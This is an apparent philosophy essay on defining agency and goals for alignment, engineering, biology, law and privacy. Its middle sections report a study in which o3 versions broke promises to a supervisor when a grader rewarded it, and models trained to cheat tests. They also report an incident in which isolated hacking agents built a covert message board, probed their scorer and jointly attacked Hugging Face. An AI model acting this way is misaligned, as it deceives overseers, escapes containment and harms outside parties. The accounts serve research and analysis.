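The argument also applies to some uses of "goal" more than others. If developers retrain a model until a detector finds no dangerous goals, they will favour models whose dangerous goals the detector misses, so the definition behind the detector has to be very good. If they use the detector only once, to check a finished model, a rougher definition may be enough. Wentworth also concedes that people solved the problem of bad nails with markets and reputations before anyone had a theory of either, and that one cipher was obviously secure before anyone could prove it. So developers might succeed in aligning an AI system without True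 Names, but in Wentworth's view they could easily fail without noticing.

### Letting the application guide the definition

Wentworth also influenced Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, who had tried to clarify goal-directedness by starting from intuitions. Shimi had argued against starting from the concept's uses because the arguments about AI risk that use it rely on the same intuitions. After Wentworth challenged this approach, Shimi decided that starting from intuitions had been a mistake. Without an application in mind, Shimi had followed interesting tangents and could not tell whether they were relevant.

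Shimi then listed four applications and worked out what each requires of a definition:

- Many goals seem to give a system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. If goal-directedness explains this tendency, then a system with very little goal-directedness should not have it.
- Researchers often assume that a system with a goal behaves optimally, although no real system does so on a hard task. The definition should therefore cover merely competent systems, such as an average chess player.
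- Training may produce a network that itself searches for good plans. Such a network should count as goal-directed, but other networks may count too.
- Some researchers think a system that does whatever its overseer would approve of is less dangerous than one that maximizes a fixed quantity. It should come out as less goal-directed.

These requirements settle some disputed cases. Suppose a huge table of stored answers behaves exactly like a planner that resists being switched off. People may disagree about whether the table has goals, but it is as dangerous as the planner, so by the first requirement it must count as fairly goal-directed. A bacterium must too, since it seeks food and avoids poisons. The application determines which part of the concept matters, as Hilbert's problem did when it made feasibility irrelevant.

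The four requirements are less useful as a test of success. Several different definitions could meet all four, and the fourth assumes an answer that Shimi had not been able to justify. Part of Shimi's original worry also remains, because checking the first requirement means knowing which subgoals are useful for most goals, and that already takes some idea of what a goal is. Logicians, by contrast, could say what a solution to the decision problem would do without using any definition of "method".

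This may be why it is hard to tell when work on the theory of agents has succeeded. *Agent foundations*, an essay by a researcher in the field, says that such work isn't quite science, which tests its models against observations, or mathematics, which derives theorems from axioms. An application could provide a third kind of test, but only if people can describe the application independently.

### Four communities and their questions

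Software engineers, like alignment researchers, want a better concept of agency. Foster (2026) sets out their practical reason in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*. Computer scientists organize their work around concepts such as the process, a running program that an operating system can isolate from others, schedule and stop. Foster proposes adding the agent to these concepts, and writes that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal".

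Foster's agents persist over time, decide for themselves when to act, pursue goals, and work in environments that nobody has fully described in advance. Older programs have some of these properties, but Foster distinguishes them from agents built on large language models. A program that manages a cluster of computers may run for years and correct faults unprompted, but it follows rules that developers wrote beforehand. An agent built on a large language model can take a goal stated in ordinary language and work out a new course of action. Operating systems can limit how much memory a process uses, but they can't express how much a goal is worth or what authority an agent has to pursue it. Foster thinks this explains why deployed agents so often run up huge costs or follow malicious instructions they find on a web page.

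The proposal seems useful. Unlike logicians and biologists, engineers can build systems to fit a definition, as they did with processes, so the definition doesn't have to match anything that existed before. But Foster's definition depends on already knowing what a goal is. An engineer can usually treat the instructions as the goal, whereas alignment researchers worry about systems that pursue something other than their instructions. The distinction between following a policy and generating one also depends partly on how we describe the system. Foster acknowledges that a language model in use is itself a fixed function, and draws the distinction by whether designers had to supply a model of the task or list the relevant behaviours, which is partly a fact about how people made the system.

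Biologists have several questions of their own. The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes three contexts in which people attribute goals in biology. One is a mid-twentieth-century debate about why living things in general seem to aim at ends, and another is about whether non-human animals are capable of goal-directed behaviour. A plant growing towards the light is relevant to the first but may be irrelevant to the second. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama want to explain how an organism can make a mistake. Many philosophers base the answer on what evolution selected a trait to do, but Barandiaran and Rama base it on how the organism maintains itself now.

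Regulators need a definition that settles which systems a rule covers and that companies can't escape by renaming a product. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not define "agent". It applies to "AI systems", which it defines in terms close to those used by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. An AI system is roughly a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, "for explicit or implicit objectives". An explanatory note in the Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so an ordinary thermostat is not covered. Under the same note, a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose, but the Act gives no method for identifying them.

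| Who | What they want to know | A case that matters to them |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | What will this system pursue in new situations? | A trained network with no obvious part that stores a goal |
| Software engineers | What may this program spend, change and delegate? | A language model with tools |
| Biologists | When does an organism's activity succeed or fail? | A bacterium searching for food |
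| Regulators | Does the rule apply, and who is responsible? | A product whose maker avoids the word "agent" |

One definition of "agent" is unlikely to serve all of them. Foster's covers the language model and leaves out the bacterium, and a definition based on self-maintenance does the opposite. We could define an agent as anything that meets either definition, but few interesting laws would probably hold for such a mixed class, so the definition would not be fruitful in Carnap's sense.

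"Goal" is more promising. In a standard test from animal psychology, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make the food unattractive, for instance by giving the rat some that makes it ill. If the rat then presses less, the pressing was directed at the food, and if it doesn't, the pressing was a habit. Kenton and colleagues' test is very similar. It changes what a mouse's choices lead to and checks whether the mouse adapts. Psychologists and AI researchers wanted a test for different reasons, so the similarity is some evidence that they have found a concept useful to both. Engineers and regulators could use it too, though a court might find the experiments hard to arrange.

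### Testing for one motive at a time

Researchers can already answer some questions about what AI systems pursue, without a general definition. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied models trained by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's outputs and training favours high-scoring ones. They wanted to know whether such a model does what its users and developers want or whatever it believes the grader rewards. Both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what users and developers want.

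Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, on a specified range of tasks. To measure it, they changed those beliefs by training one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and the company's leaders prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the models had no such description to imitate. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve them or suspect a test.

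An earlier version of the method changed beliefs about only one party at a time, and it failed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law required a certain style of code, concluded that the leaders must want to obey the law, and adopted the style. Setting two parties against each other removes the ambiguity about which one the model is trying to please.

The most striking results come from a task in which a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and can finish the job only by breaking the promise. Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run without safety training:

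| Version | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents gave the company's leaders the opposite preference. Højmark and colleagues use log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), for most of their comparisons because percentages near 0 or 100 have little room to move. On that scale, the gap between the two columns is about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of tasks and four versions of o3. On average, the models increasingly chose the option the grader preferred as training went on, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less.

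To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models, each to please a known party. The method mostly identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They blame that model's training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader, but the result also shows that the measure doesn't always give the expected answer. Better evidence comes from two models that another organization, Redwood Research, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it in one model, and from 2 to 15 in the other.

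This is a comparative concept in Carnap's sense. We can use it to say that one version of a model is more reward-seeking than another on certain tasks without deciding whether either is an agent. It doesn't distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else.

### Inferring a motive after the fact

Investigators of a real incident can't always run experiments like these. In July 2026, OpenAI tested AI agents on hacking tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported OpenAI's early account that the agents wanted to steal solutions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates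 AI systems, called for investigations into the "motives" behind such incidents and how training produced them.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark scored their work. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

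Several facts support this. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved in the permitted way, and many were already confident of this. Within hours of setting up the message board, they worked out how to produce the codes that were supposed to prove success, so they did not need to steal them. But they mistakenly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not included this check. Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to learn more about the scorer on the others' behalf. That is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score, and it leaves it less clear whether the motive belonged to each agent or to the group.

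The difference between the two motives matters in practice, because protecting the answers better would not have helped much if the agents already had them. Wijk and colleagues could draw this conclusion without defining "motive", because they only had to choose between a few explanations that predicted different behaviour.

Their evidence has weaknesses, though. They could not run the main model, so they could not test, for example, whether the agents would still have attacked Hugging Face if they had known that nobody would check their transcripts. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to copies of a model that had taken part in the attack. These AI analysts made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying.

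Experiments would have helped. *Why did my model do that?*, a study of similar puzzles in other models, found that the best way to test an explanation was to change the prompt and observe the effect, though it isn't always clear what else the change affects. It also recommends combining several methods, since there is usually no independent record of the true motive. Different methods can give very different results. According to a comment on the study, Kimi K2 Thinking had read a file containing a secret number, and it called this legitimate 80% of the time when researchers asked within the same conversation, but never when they showed it the whole conversation from outside. The commenter suggests that the idea of a fixed motive begins to break down in cases like this.

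Both 2026 studies looked for evidence that a particular motive was present. Showing that a system has no dangerous motive is harder. Højmark and colleagues say that if their method found no reward-seeking in a new model, it would be unclear whether the model lacked that motive or the documents had failed to change its beliefs. They also can't rule out that some party they didn't test influences a model more than the grader does. A longer list of tests would help with known motives, but proving that a model has no dangerous motive would require covering motives nobody has listed.

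## Concepts that depend on norms or interpretation

A complete list of possible motives may be impossible. Some philosophers think we discover what people want only by making sense of them as a whole, or that calling something an agent involves judging how it ought to behave. If either view is right, agency may belong with concepts such as cruelty, democracy and belief, which people use competently without an exact definition.

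These concepts seem to resist formalization for different reasons. Calling someone "cruel" may require evaluating what they did. People who use the word "democracy" argue about its proper use, and that argument is part of using the word. We may be able to attribute a belief to someone only as part of interpreting everything they say and do. Agency could share one of these features and lack the others.

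### Evaluation

Calling an act cruel both describes and condemns it. Non-cognitivists think value judgements express attitudes instead of stating facts. Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, explains that they believe they can separate the description from the condemnation. If they are right, someone who didn't mind cruelty could still learn which acts are cruel, and a formal definition could keep the description and drop the condemnation.

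The philosopher John McDowell disagreed, arguing in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that nobody can write down what virtue requires as a set of rules, because cases will always turn up in which following the rules mechanically seems wrong. "Cruel" is a stock example in the later debate. Suppose we define it as causing unnecessary suffering. Then a joke that humiliates a shy guest is cruel, but painful dental treatment isn't, because the pain is necessary. But deciding whether suffering is necessary means weighing it against other things, which is an evaluation. Perhaps cruel acts have nothing in common that an outsider could recognize without understanding why people object to them.

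McDowell supported this view with Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. A pupil who has learned to add two might write 1000, 1004, 1008 and sincerely believe he is continuing in the same way. No finite number of examples rules out his interpretation. But the puzzle applies to addition, which mathematicians formalized without difficulty, so it can't show by itself that "cruel" resists formalization. The argument also depends on the claim that cruel acts share no pattern an outsider could learn, and the main evidence is that attempts to state one have failed.

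Agency seems different, because a detective can work out that a burglar wanted the silver without approving or disapproving of it. Having a goal does bring a standard of success and failure, since a mouse that wants cheese makes a mistake when it takes the wrong tunnel. But this standard comes from the mouse's goal, and we can apply it without caring whether the mouse eats.

### Norms without approval

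It is hard to say where the standard comes from when a system can't tell us. Barandiaran and colleagues require even a minimal agent to follow norms of its own, and they connect these norms with the agent keeping itself in existence. Suppose a bacterium has 10 units of energy, uses one a minute and dies when it has none left. Sugar is six minutes away in one direction and 15 minutes away in the other. The bacterium can reach the nearer sugar with four units left, but if it swims the other way, it dies after ten minutes. Even a doctor who hopes the bacterium will die can agree that swimming the other way is a mistake relative to survival.

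So we can state this norm in purely causal terms, but it is less clear that survival is the right norm. A candle flame also maintains itself, because its heat melts the wax and draws in fresh air. Barandiaran and colleagues can exclude the flame because they also require an agent to regulate its interaction with its surroundings. Pacific salmon are a harder case, because they swim upstream to spawn and then die, and it would be odd to say that they had failed.

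Many philosophers of biology appeal to evolutionary history instead. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals with hearts left more descendants. On this view, a heart that doesn't pump has failed to do what natural selection favoured hearts for. This is a claim about history and doesn't depend on anyone valuing hearts. The view also works well for the salmon, since their ancestors left descendants by spawning.

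But if lightning assembled an exact copy of a mouse, the copy would have no history of selection. It would therefore have no goals on this account, even while it ran towards the cheese. A history of selection may also fail to determine what the goal is. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which in its ancestors' ponds were mostly flies. We can describe selection as favouring either catching flies or catching small dark things, and the frog's past behaviour fits both descriptions.

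Training an AI system raises a similar problem. If a system was rewarded for reaching a red cross, its training history may not show whether the goal was the colour or the shape. Under a norm based on that history, a system that had learned some other goal would also count as failing, even though it may be succeeding at the goal it learned.

Roughly, according to the philosopher Ernest Nagel, a system is directed towards a state if its parts compensate for disturbances so that it reaches or keeps that state. This analysis of goal-directedness does not rely on survival or history, and it is closer to something engineers can measure. But it does not easily cover a hungry mouse searching an empty box, because the mouse never reaches its goal of finding food.

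It therefore seems possible to state norms for agents without evaluating anything. But the available norms conflict, so anyone who wants to define "goal" exactly has to choose a standard. For example, a chess program that loses its queen has made a mistake by its designers' standard, but not by the standard of maintaining its body, because it has no body.

### Contested concepts

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, imagines a game like skittles. Some teams concentrate on speed, others on direction or spin. There are no points or referees, and the season never ends. The champions are whichever team plays best, so each team's supporters call their own team the champions and try to persuade everyone else. They know other people judge by different standards.

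Gallie thinks the supporters' dispute can be genuine, even if they seem to be using one word for several different things. His reasons are that all the teams are trying to play as well as some earlier team they all admire, and that each may play better because of the competition. No general principle shows who is right, but the supporters can still give respectable arguments.

Gallie lists seven conditions and applies them to democracy. Some people think democracy is mainly the power to choose and remove governments, others think it is mainly equal access to political office, and others think it is mainly continuous participation in politics. The table compares this example with agency.

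| Condition | Democracy | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| The term credits someone with a valued achievement | Yes | Only in some uses |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes | Yes, if we read "capacity" for "achievement" |
| People can rank the parts differently | Yes | Yes: planning, adapting or self-maintenance |
| New circumstances can change what counts | Yes | Yes, as with language models |
| Each side knows that others dispute its use and has some grasp of their reasons | Yes | Usually |
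| All sides accept the authority of a common model | Loosely, a tradition of revolts against inequality | No: humans for some, simple cells for others |
| Competition between uses helps to develop the achievement | Gallie is unsure | Perhaps, for theories of agency |

Agency meets several of the conditions, but usually not the requirement that the term express praise. Calling a bacterium an agent, for example, does not praise it. Gallie thought this requirement was essential because, when we are only describing facts, it would be absurd to insist on one ranking of a concept's parts without some special reason. He suspected that no purely descriptive concept met the three conditions of having several parts, allowing different rankings of them and being open to change. Stability, a concept ecologists dispute, may be an exception, although "stable" often sounds like praise.

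In other uses, calling something an agent does involve a value judgment. People who call a company an agent may want to hold it responsible, and people who say an animal isn't one may be denying it a certain moral standing. Disputes about those uses could be of the kind Gallie described. An engineer can ask whether a program would adapt if its actions had different effects without settling those disputes.

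Even a contested concept can have exact versions. Supporters of the fast-bowling team could define the champions as the team with the highest average bowling speed, and anyone with a stopwatch could check it. Supporters of the other teams would reject the definition. So a definition of a contested concept may not gain the wide acceptance that the definition of calculability has, and making it more precise doesn't help.

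### Davidson's argument

Davidson gave a different reason for doubting that psychology can be exact in the way physics is. Davidson's *Mental Events* (1970) defends three claims that seem inconsistent: mental events cause physical ones and the reverse, causes and effects always fall under strict laws, and there are no strict laws for predicting or explaining mental events. A strict law is as precise and free of exceptions as possible, unlike a rule of thumb. The argument that no strict laws connect mental and physical descriptions runs roughly as follows:

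1. We can't attribute beliefs and desires one at a time. If someone says "yes" when asked whether there is life on Mars, this shows that he believes it only if he understands English, noticed the question and meant to answer it. Each repair to the definition mentions another mental state.
2. The beliefs and desires we attribute must be largely rational. We can recognize a mistake only against a background of true and consistent beliefs.
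3. We must therefore be ready to revise any attribution if another would make better sense of the person as a whole.
4. Physical descriptions don't answer to this standard of rationality. They have principles of their own.
5. A strict law needs concepts that belong together in one comprehensive theory, with shared principles of this kind.
6. So no strict law connects mental descriptions with physical ones.

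Davidson illustrates such a principle with the measurement of length. Suppose that one rod seems longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first. We would probably suspect the test, or doubt that the rods are rigid, because we can't assign lengths unless "longer than" is transitive. Assigning beliefs and desires similarly depends on rationality, so when someone's preferences seem circular, we look for another description of their choices.

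Suppose there were a strict law that a certain brain state always comes with a desire for an apple. A scanner detects the state in someone, but everything she says and does makes more sense if she doesn't want one. If we conclude that she doesn't, the law isn't strict. If we always trust the scanner, we have stopped attributing desires by making sense of people, and on Davidson's view that means we are no longer talking about desires.

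Davidson also thought there were no strict laws within psychology, because too many non-mental things affect the mind. A blow to the head, for instance, can interrupt any train of thought.

The philosopher Patrick Suppes, who had worked with Davidson on experiments, replied in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science* that physics is holistic too. In some theories of gravity, for instance, a system may be impossible to isolate from fields that are present everywhere. This weakens any argument that relies on holism alone, but Davidson had already conceded that physical theories are interdependent in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* emphasizes two other points: we never have all the evidence about a person, and we judge interpretations partly by an ideal of rationality.

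The fifth premise seems the most open to doubt, since scientists have connected concepts that began with separate principles. Physicists measured heat long before they explained it by the motion of molecules, and they connected the two by adjusting both theories. Davidson could answer that heat and motion were both physical from the start. He admitted that nothing he could say about the matter would count as a proof.

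### What the argument leaves open

Davidson's argument doesn't exclude a definition with the right extension, only a strict law that would guarantee it. He thought that every mental event that causes or results from a physical one is itself a physical event, and he accepted that rough generalizations about minds are useful for prediction. He even allowed that some long physical description might apply to exactly the cases in which someone has a certain belief, though we would have no reason to trust the match as more than roughly true.

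Concepts that depend on norms or interpretation can still have formal models. Lee (2010) says in *Reclaiming Davidson's Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology* that Davidson's early experiments with Suppes treated rationality as a practical assumption for studying decisions, not as a necessary condition of interpretation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is likewise exact, even though it is not a law about brains.

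In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson dispute that an interpreter who knew all the physical facts could use decision theory to work out what anyone believes and wants, as some philosophers hope. One reason for caution is that the behaviour of the woman with the umbrella fits opposite desires unless we assume that she is roughly rational.

How far this applies to agency depends on the system. Davidson's argument doesn't apply to a thermostat, which has one stored setting and no web of beliefs. It may apply to an AI system that reasons about its situation and explains its actions. If it does, a detector could still be a very good guide to the system's goals, but a proof that relied on the detector never being wrong would be hard to justify.

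### Patterns that anyone can bet on

Even if attributing goals is a matter of interpretation, Dennett argues that not every interpretation is as good as any other, because interpretations can succeed or fail at prediction. We take the intentional stance towards something when we treat it as having beliefs and desires and predict that it will act rationally on them. This makes it easy to predict that someone will duck if you throw a brick at them. Predicting it from the light reaching their eyes and the chemistry of their nerves would be hopeless.

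In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposes that such a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit copy. He printed six pictures, each with ten rows of 90 dots, using a program that drew five black bars and then changed some of the dots at random. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A shorter description might describe the bars and then list the dots that don't fit.

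How much this saves depends on the number of errors and on how one lists them. Giving each wrong dot a number from 1 to 900 takes 10 bits per dot. A better code numbers all the possible sets of k wrong dots, which takes about log₂ C(900, k) bits, where C(900, k) is the number of such sets. If the share of wrong dots is exactly as stated, the results are:

| Wrong dots | Number | Listed one by one | Better code |
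|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 bits | 70 bits |
| 10% | 90 | 900 bits | 418 bits |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 bits | 725 bits |
| 33% | 297 | 2,970 bits | 818 bits |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 bits | 895 bits |

Describing the bars and the number of wrong dots also takes some bits. At 33% there is still room for this within 900 bits, but at 50% there isn't, and the bars are no longer there. The simple list already saves nothing at 10%, which shows why it matters that a short description exists, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

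Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off or stays off. People have shown how to build a general-purpose computer from patterns of such cells, so one could build a chess player. Predicting its next move from the rule alone would mean following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who saw that it was playing chess could predict the move with far less work by looking for a good one, though the prediction would sometimes be wrong.

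People can bet on such predictions, so their accuracy depends on facts that are independent of the interpreter. Dennett remarks that astrologers also see elaborate patterns, but that people have got rich only by selling those patterns, never by betting on them.

### When two interpretations both work

Success at prediction doesn't always single out one interpretation. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones interpret the same woman, Ella, differently. Suppose they each make the same number of predictions, 1,000. They are both right on 700 and both wrong on 100. Only one of them is right on each of the other 200, and each is right on half of those, so both are right 80% of the time overall. If there is no pattern in their mistakes that either could use to improve, Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which of them has found Ella's real beliefs, even if they disagreed about something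 as serious as whether she would kill herself.

Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which report the same facts in different numbers. Dennett thinks this understates the disagreement, because rival interpretations, unlike the two scales, can make different predictions. If he is right, a measure of goals could be objective without giving a unique answer. Orseau and colleagues calculate whether something is an agent or a device, which is a formal version of choosing a stance.

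Critics have objected that Dennett's test lets in too many patterns. Millhouse (2021) suggests asking how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the system really has it, a short program should be able to interpret it that way. For instance, we could read a chess game into the raindrops on a window, but only with a key that listed what each drop meant, and the key would contain the whole game. This seems a useful addition, but it doesn't exclude every trivial goal, since "rolling downhill" is a very simple interpretation of a rock.

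Prediction also leaves open some questions about a goal's content. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* asks whether wanting cheese only with olives counts as wanting cheese, and whether acquiring legal rights to some cheese would satisfy the goal. We could test the mouse's taste for olives, but no experiment would give us a reason to describe its goal in terms of legal ownership. Ownership might matter for a person or a company.

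### Whether agency is a natural kind

A natural kind is a category, such as gold, that reflects how the world is, not just what people find convenient. In a recent online exchange, an AI safety researcher argued that agency isn't a natural kind. On this view, humans are bundles of impulses, habits and reasoning, and "agent" is a useful summary of how the bundle behaves. The researcher argued that treating agency as a natural kind tempts people to think that real agents maximize utility and that humans are defective examples.

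The researcher also questioned a common argument that agents will end up as utility maximizers, which is that a trader could otherwise lead them through a series of swaps that left them worse off. Suppose someone would rather be a good writer than a bad one, but has no preference between either of those careers and one in law. She might swap a career as a good writer for one in law, and then swap that for a career as a bad writer. She can avoid this by refusing any swap that isn't a clear improvement, without ever ranking writing against law. One could still describe her as maximizing something, but that is true of almost any behaviour.

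One critic replied that this confuses agency with rationality. Whether preferences must be complete is a question about rational choice, and many accounts of agency don't mention utility. This is right as far as it goes, since a person with inconsistent preferences is still an agent. The researcher largely agreed, but thought that people often tacitly assume agents will try to become rational.

The critic also objected that the standard for a natural kind was too high, or at least unclear. If a concept qualifies by being useful in science, agency may qualify as well as many concepts in biology do. The researcher meant that a natural kind should have a clear boundary, or be a clear property that things have to some degree, and conceded that "natural kind" itself probably doesn't meet this standard.

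A concept is easier to explicate if the features people associate with it tend to occur together, even if it isn't a natural kind in the strict sense. In animals, sensing, learning, pursuing food and avoiding harm usually go together. AI systems can have some such features without others. For example, a chess program can plan very well without learning during a game or protecting itself. So "agent" may work well as a biological category but less well as one that also covers machines.

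### Tables and democracy

A commenter replying to Shimi's argument against starting from the uses of goal-directedness compared agency with tables and democracy, and wrote that we shouldn't expect a formal definition of any of the three. The commenter said we should treat agency as a loose cluster of traits and ask which are worth including. For AI safety, that means finding traits that make a system dangerous but add little to its abilities, and then trying to train systems without them.

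"Table" and "democracy" lack an agreed formal definition for different reasons. "Table" has vague borders, and hardly anyone needs to know exactly where a table ends and a bench begins. A furniture importer who did need to know could adopt a rule without controversy. Many people want a definition of "democracy", but those who value different things would reject each other's definitions. "Agent" has borderline cases, like "table", and is disputed where responsibility is at stake, like "democracy". Unlike both, it has a substantial body of theorems about preference, choice and planning that a definition could use.

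The commenter also mentioned knowledge, which philosophers have tried to define for centuries. Computer scientists have an exact definition that works for some purposes, and Shimi's reply pointed to the computer scientist Joseph Halpern as a model. Under this definition, a computer in a network knows a fact if the fact holds in every state of the network that is compatible with the computer's own memory. If it sends a message and gets a receipt, it knows that the message arrived, but the other computer doesn't yet know that the receipt did. The definition helps engineers prove what a network can coordinate, but it describes people poorly because it implies that they know everything that follows from the facts they know.

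## Concepts made exact without all the preconditions

Computer scientists have also defined privacy and fairness exactly, and these two concepts are a good test of whether the four preconditions are necessary. Both words usually express value judgements, and people disagree in many cases about whether they apply, so a definition has no agreed extension to match.

### What people want from privacy

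In 1890 the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis defended privacy as a right to be let alone. Many later writers have described it as control over information about oneself. Both ideas leave some ordinary cases unsettled. Suppose a shop works out from a woman's purchases that she is pregnant and sends her advertisements for cots. Nobody spied on her or betrayed a confidence. Some people would say the shop has invaded her privacy, and others that it has drawn a sensible conclusion from its own sales records.

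Statisticians had the narrower problem of publishing useful figures about a population without exposing the people in it. In 1977 Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database should never let anyone learn something about a person that they could not have learned without it. Many people would want something close to this, but Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that a useful database can't guarantee it. Suppose a woman's exact height is sensitive, and someone knows she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. He can't work out her height until a database gives the average as, say, 66 inches. Then he knows she is 64 inches tall, even if she was never in the database.

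The general proof works like a code. Let w be 1 or 0 depending on some fact that people can learn only from the database, and let s be 1 or 0 depending on someone's secret. Suppose an adversary already knows whether w and s are equal. If w is equally likely to be 1 or 0 whatever the secret is, he can't infer anything about s from this alone. Once he gets w from the database, he can work out s. Dwork and Naor admit that this adversary is rather contrived. But under some technical conditions, a similar adversary exists for any database from which people can learn something new, so the only way to protect against all of them is to publish nothing useful.

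### Differential privacy

The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork concluded in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that a definition should measure the extra risk a person runs by being in the database. Let M be a mechanism, meaning a method for turning a database into published results, possibly with some random choices. Let D and D' be any two databases that differ only in one person's data. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

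Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D') in S]

If ε is 0, the data don't affect how likely each result is, so the results are useless. If ε is small but above 0, the results can still describe the population but hardly help anyone tell whether a particular person's data was included. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), an updated version of the 2006 paper that introduced the definition, leaves the choice of ε to policy.

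Randomized response meets the definition but is much older. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for asking people about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) explains that the method lets people deny whatever their answer seems to reveal. In a common version, each person tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

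Someone whose true answer is yes therefore says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no says it with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3 for both "yes" and "no" answers. So e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.10, which is the value *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023) gives for this version.

The survey can still estimate the share p of people whose true answer is yes, because the expected share who say "yes" is 1/4 + p/2. If 35% say "yes", the best estimate of p is 20%. But a single answer is weak evidence about the person who gave it. With p at 20%, a "yes" raises the odds that the person's true answer is yes from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a rise in probability from 20% to about 43%.

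An organization that already holds the true answers can be much more accurate, because it can add random noise to the total instead of to each answer. For 10,000 people and the same ε, the standard deviation of the error in the number of yeses falls from about 87 to about 1.3. But people then have to trust the organization with their true answers.

### What the definition gained and dropped

The new concept is fruitful in Carnap's sense because it led to general theorems. One theorem is that the values of ε add up when an organization publishes several results with independent noise. If someone answers the same question ten times with fresh coins, the ratio can reach 3¹⁰ = 59,049, and the coins no longer protect them. An organization can therefore set a total for ε in advance and stop answering questions when it reaches that total. Another theorem is that no later calculation from the published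 results can weaken the guarantee. The guarantee also holds whatever else an adversary knows. This is the kind of robustness that Wentworth wants from a True Name.

Dwork and colleagues state plainly what they gave up. Suppose a study finds that smoking is linked to lung disease, and an insurer who knows that Alice smokes concludes that she is probably at risk. The insurer would have concluded the same if Alice had stayed out of the study, so the inference doesn't violate differential privacy. That rule is sensible for someone deciding whether to take part. But the pregnant customer may object to this kind of inference, since the shop presumably learned from other customers which purchases go with pregnancy. The definition also doesn't address whether the shop should have kept her records.

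Differential privacy was defined without all the preconditions in place. A community certainly needed the concept, because US law forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything that identifies a particular person's data. Some cases were also clear, since publishing a named patient's file is a breach and publishing nothing is not. But people had no agreed list of acceptable methods for a definition to match, and differential privacy doesn't determine which methods are acceptable until somebody chooses ε. Dwork and colleagues instead defended the definition by its consequences.

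The mathematical structure came from narrowing the subject. Privacy in general has little such structure, but a database and a table of published figures are already mathematical objects. The explicandum therefore seems to have been a partly clarified concept, what a publication reveals about one participant, rather than privacy itself. If so, people can sometimes supply a missing precondition by choosing a narrower concept to explicate.

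### The census dispute

The Census Bureau has used a variant of differential privacy since 2008 for OnTheMap, which shows where people live and work, and used differential privacy for the 2020 census results. In June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned random noise from all new statistics that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. The agencies must prefer coarsening, such as grouping ages into ranges, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that noise had raised concerns that statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. As of August 2026, the Bureau planned to publish sample data in mid-2027 to help choose methods for the 2030 census.

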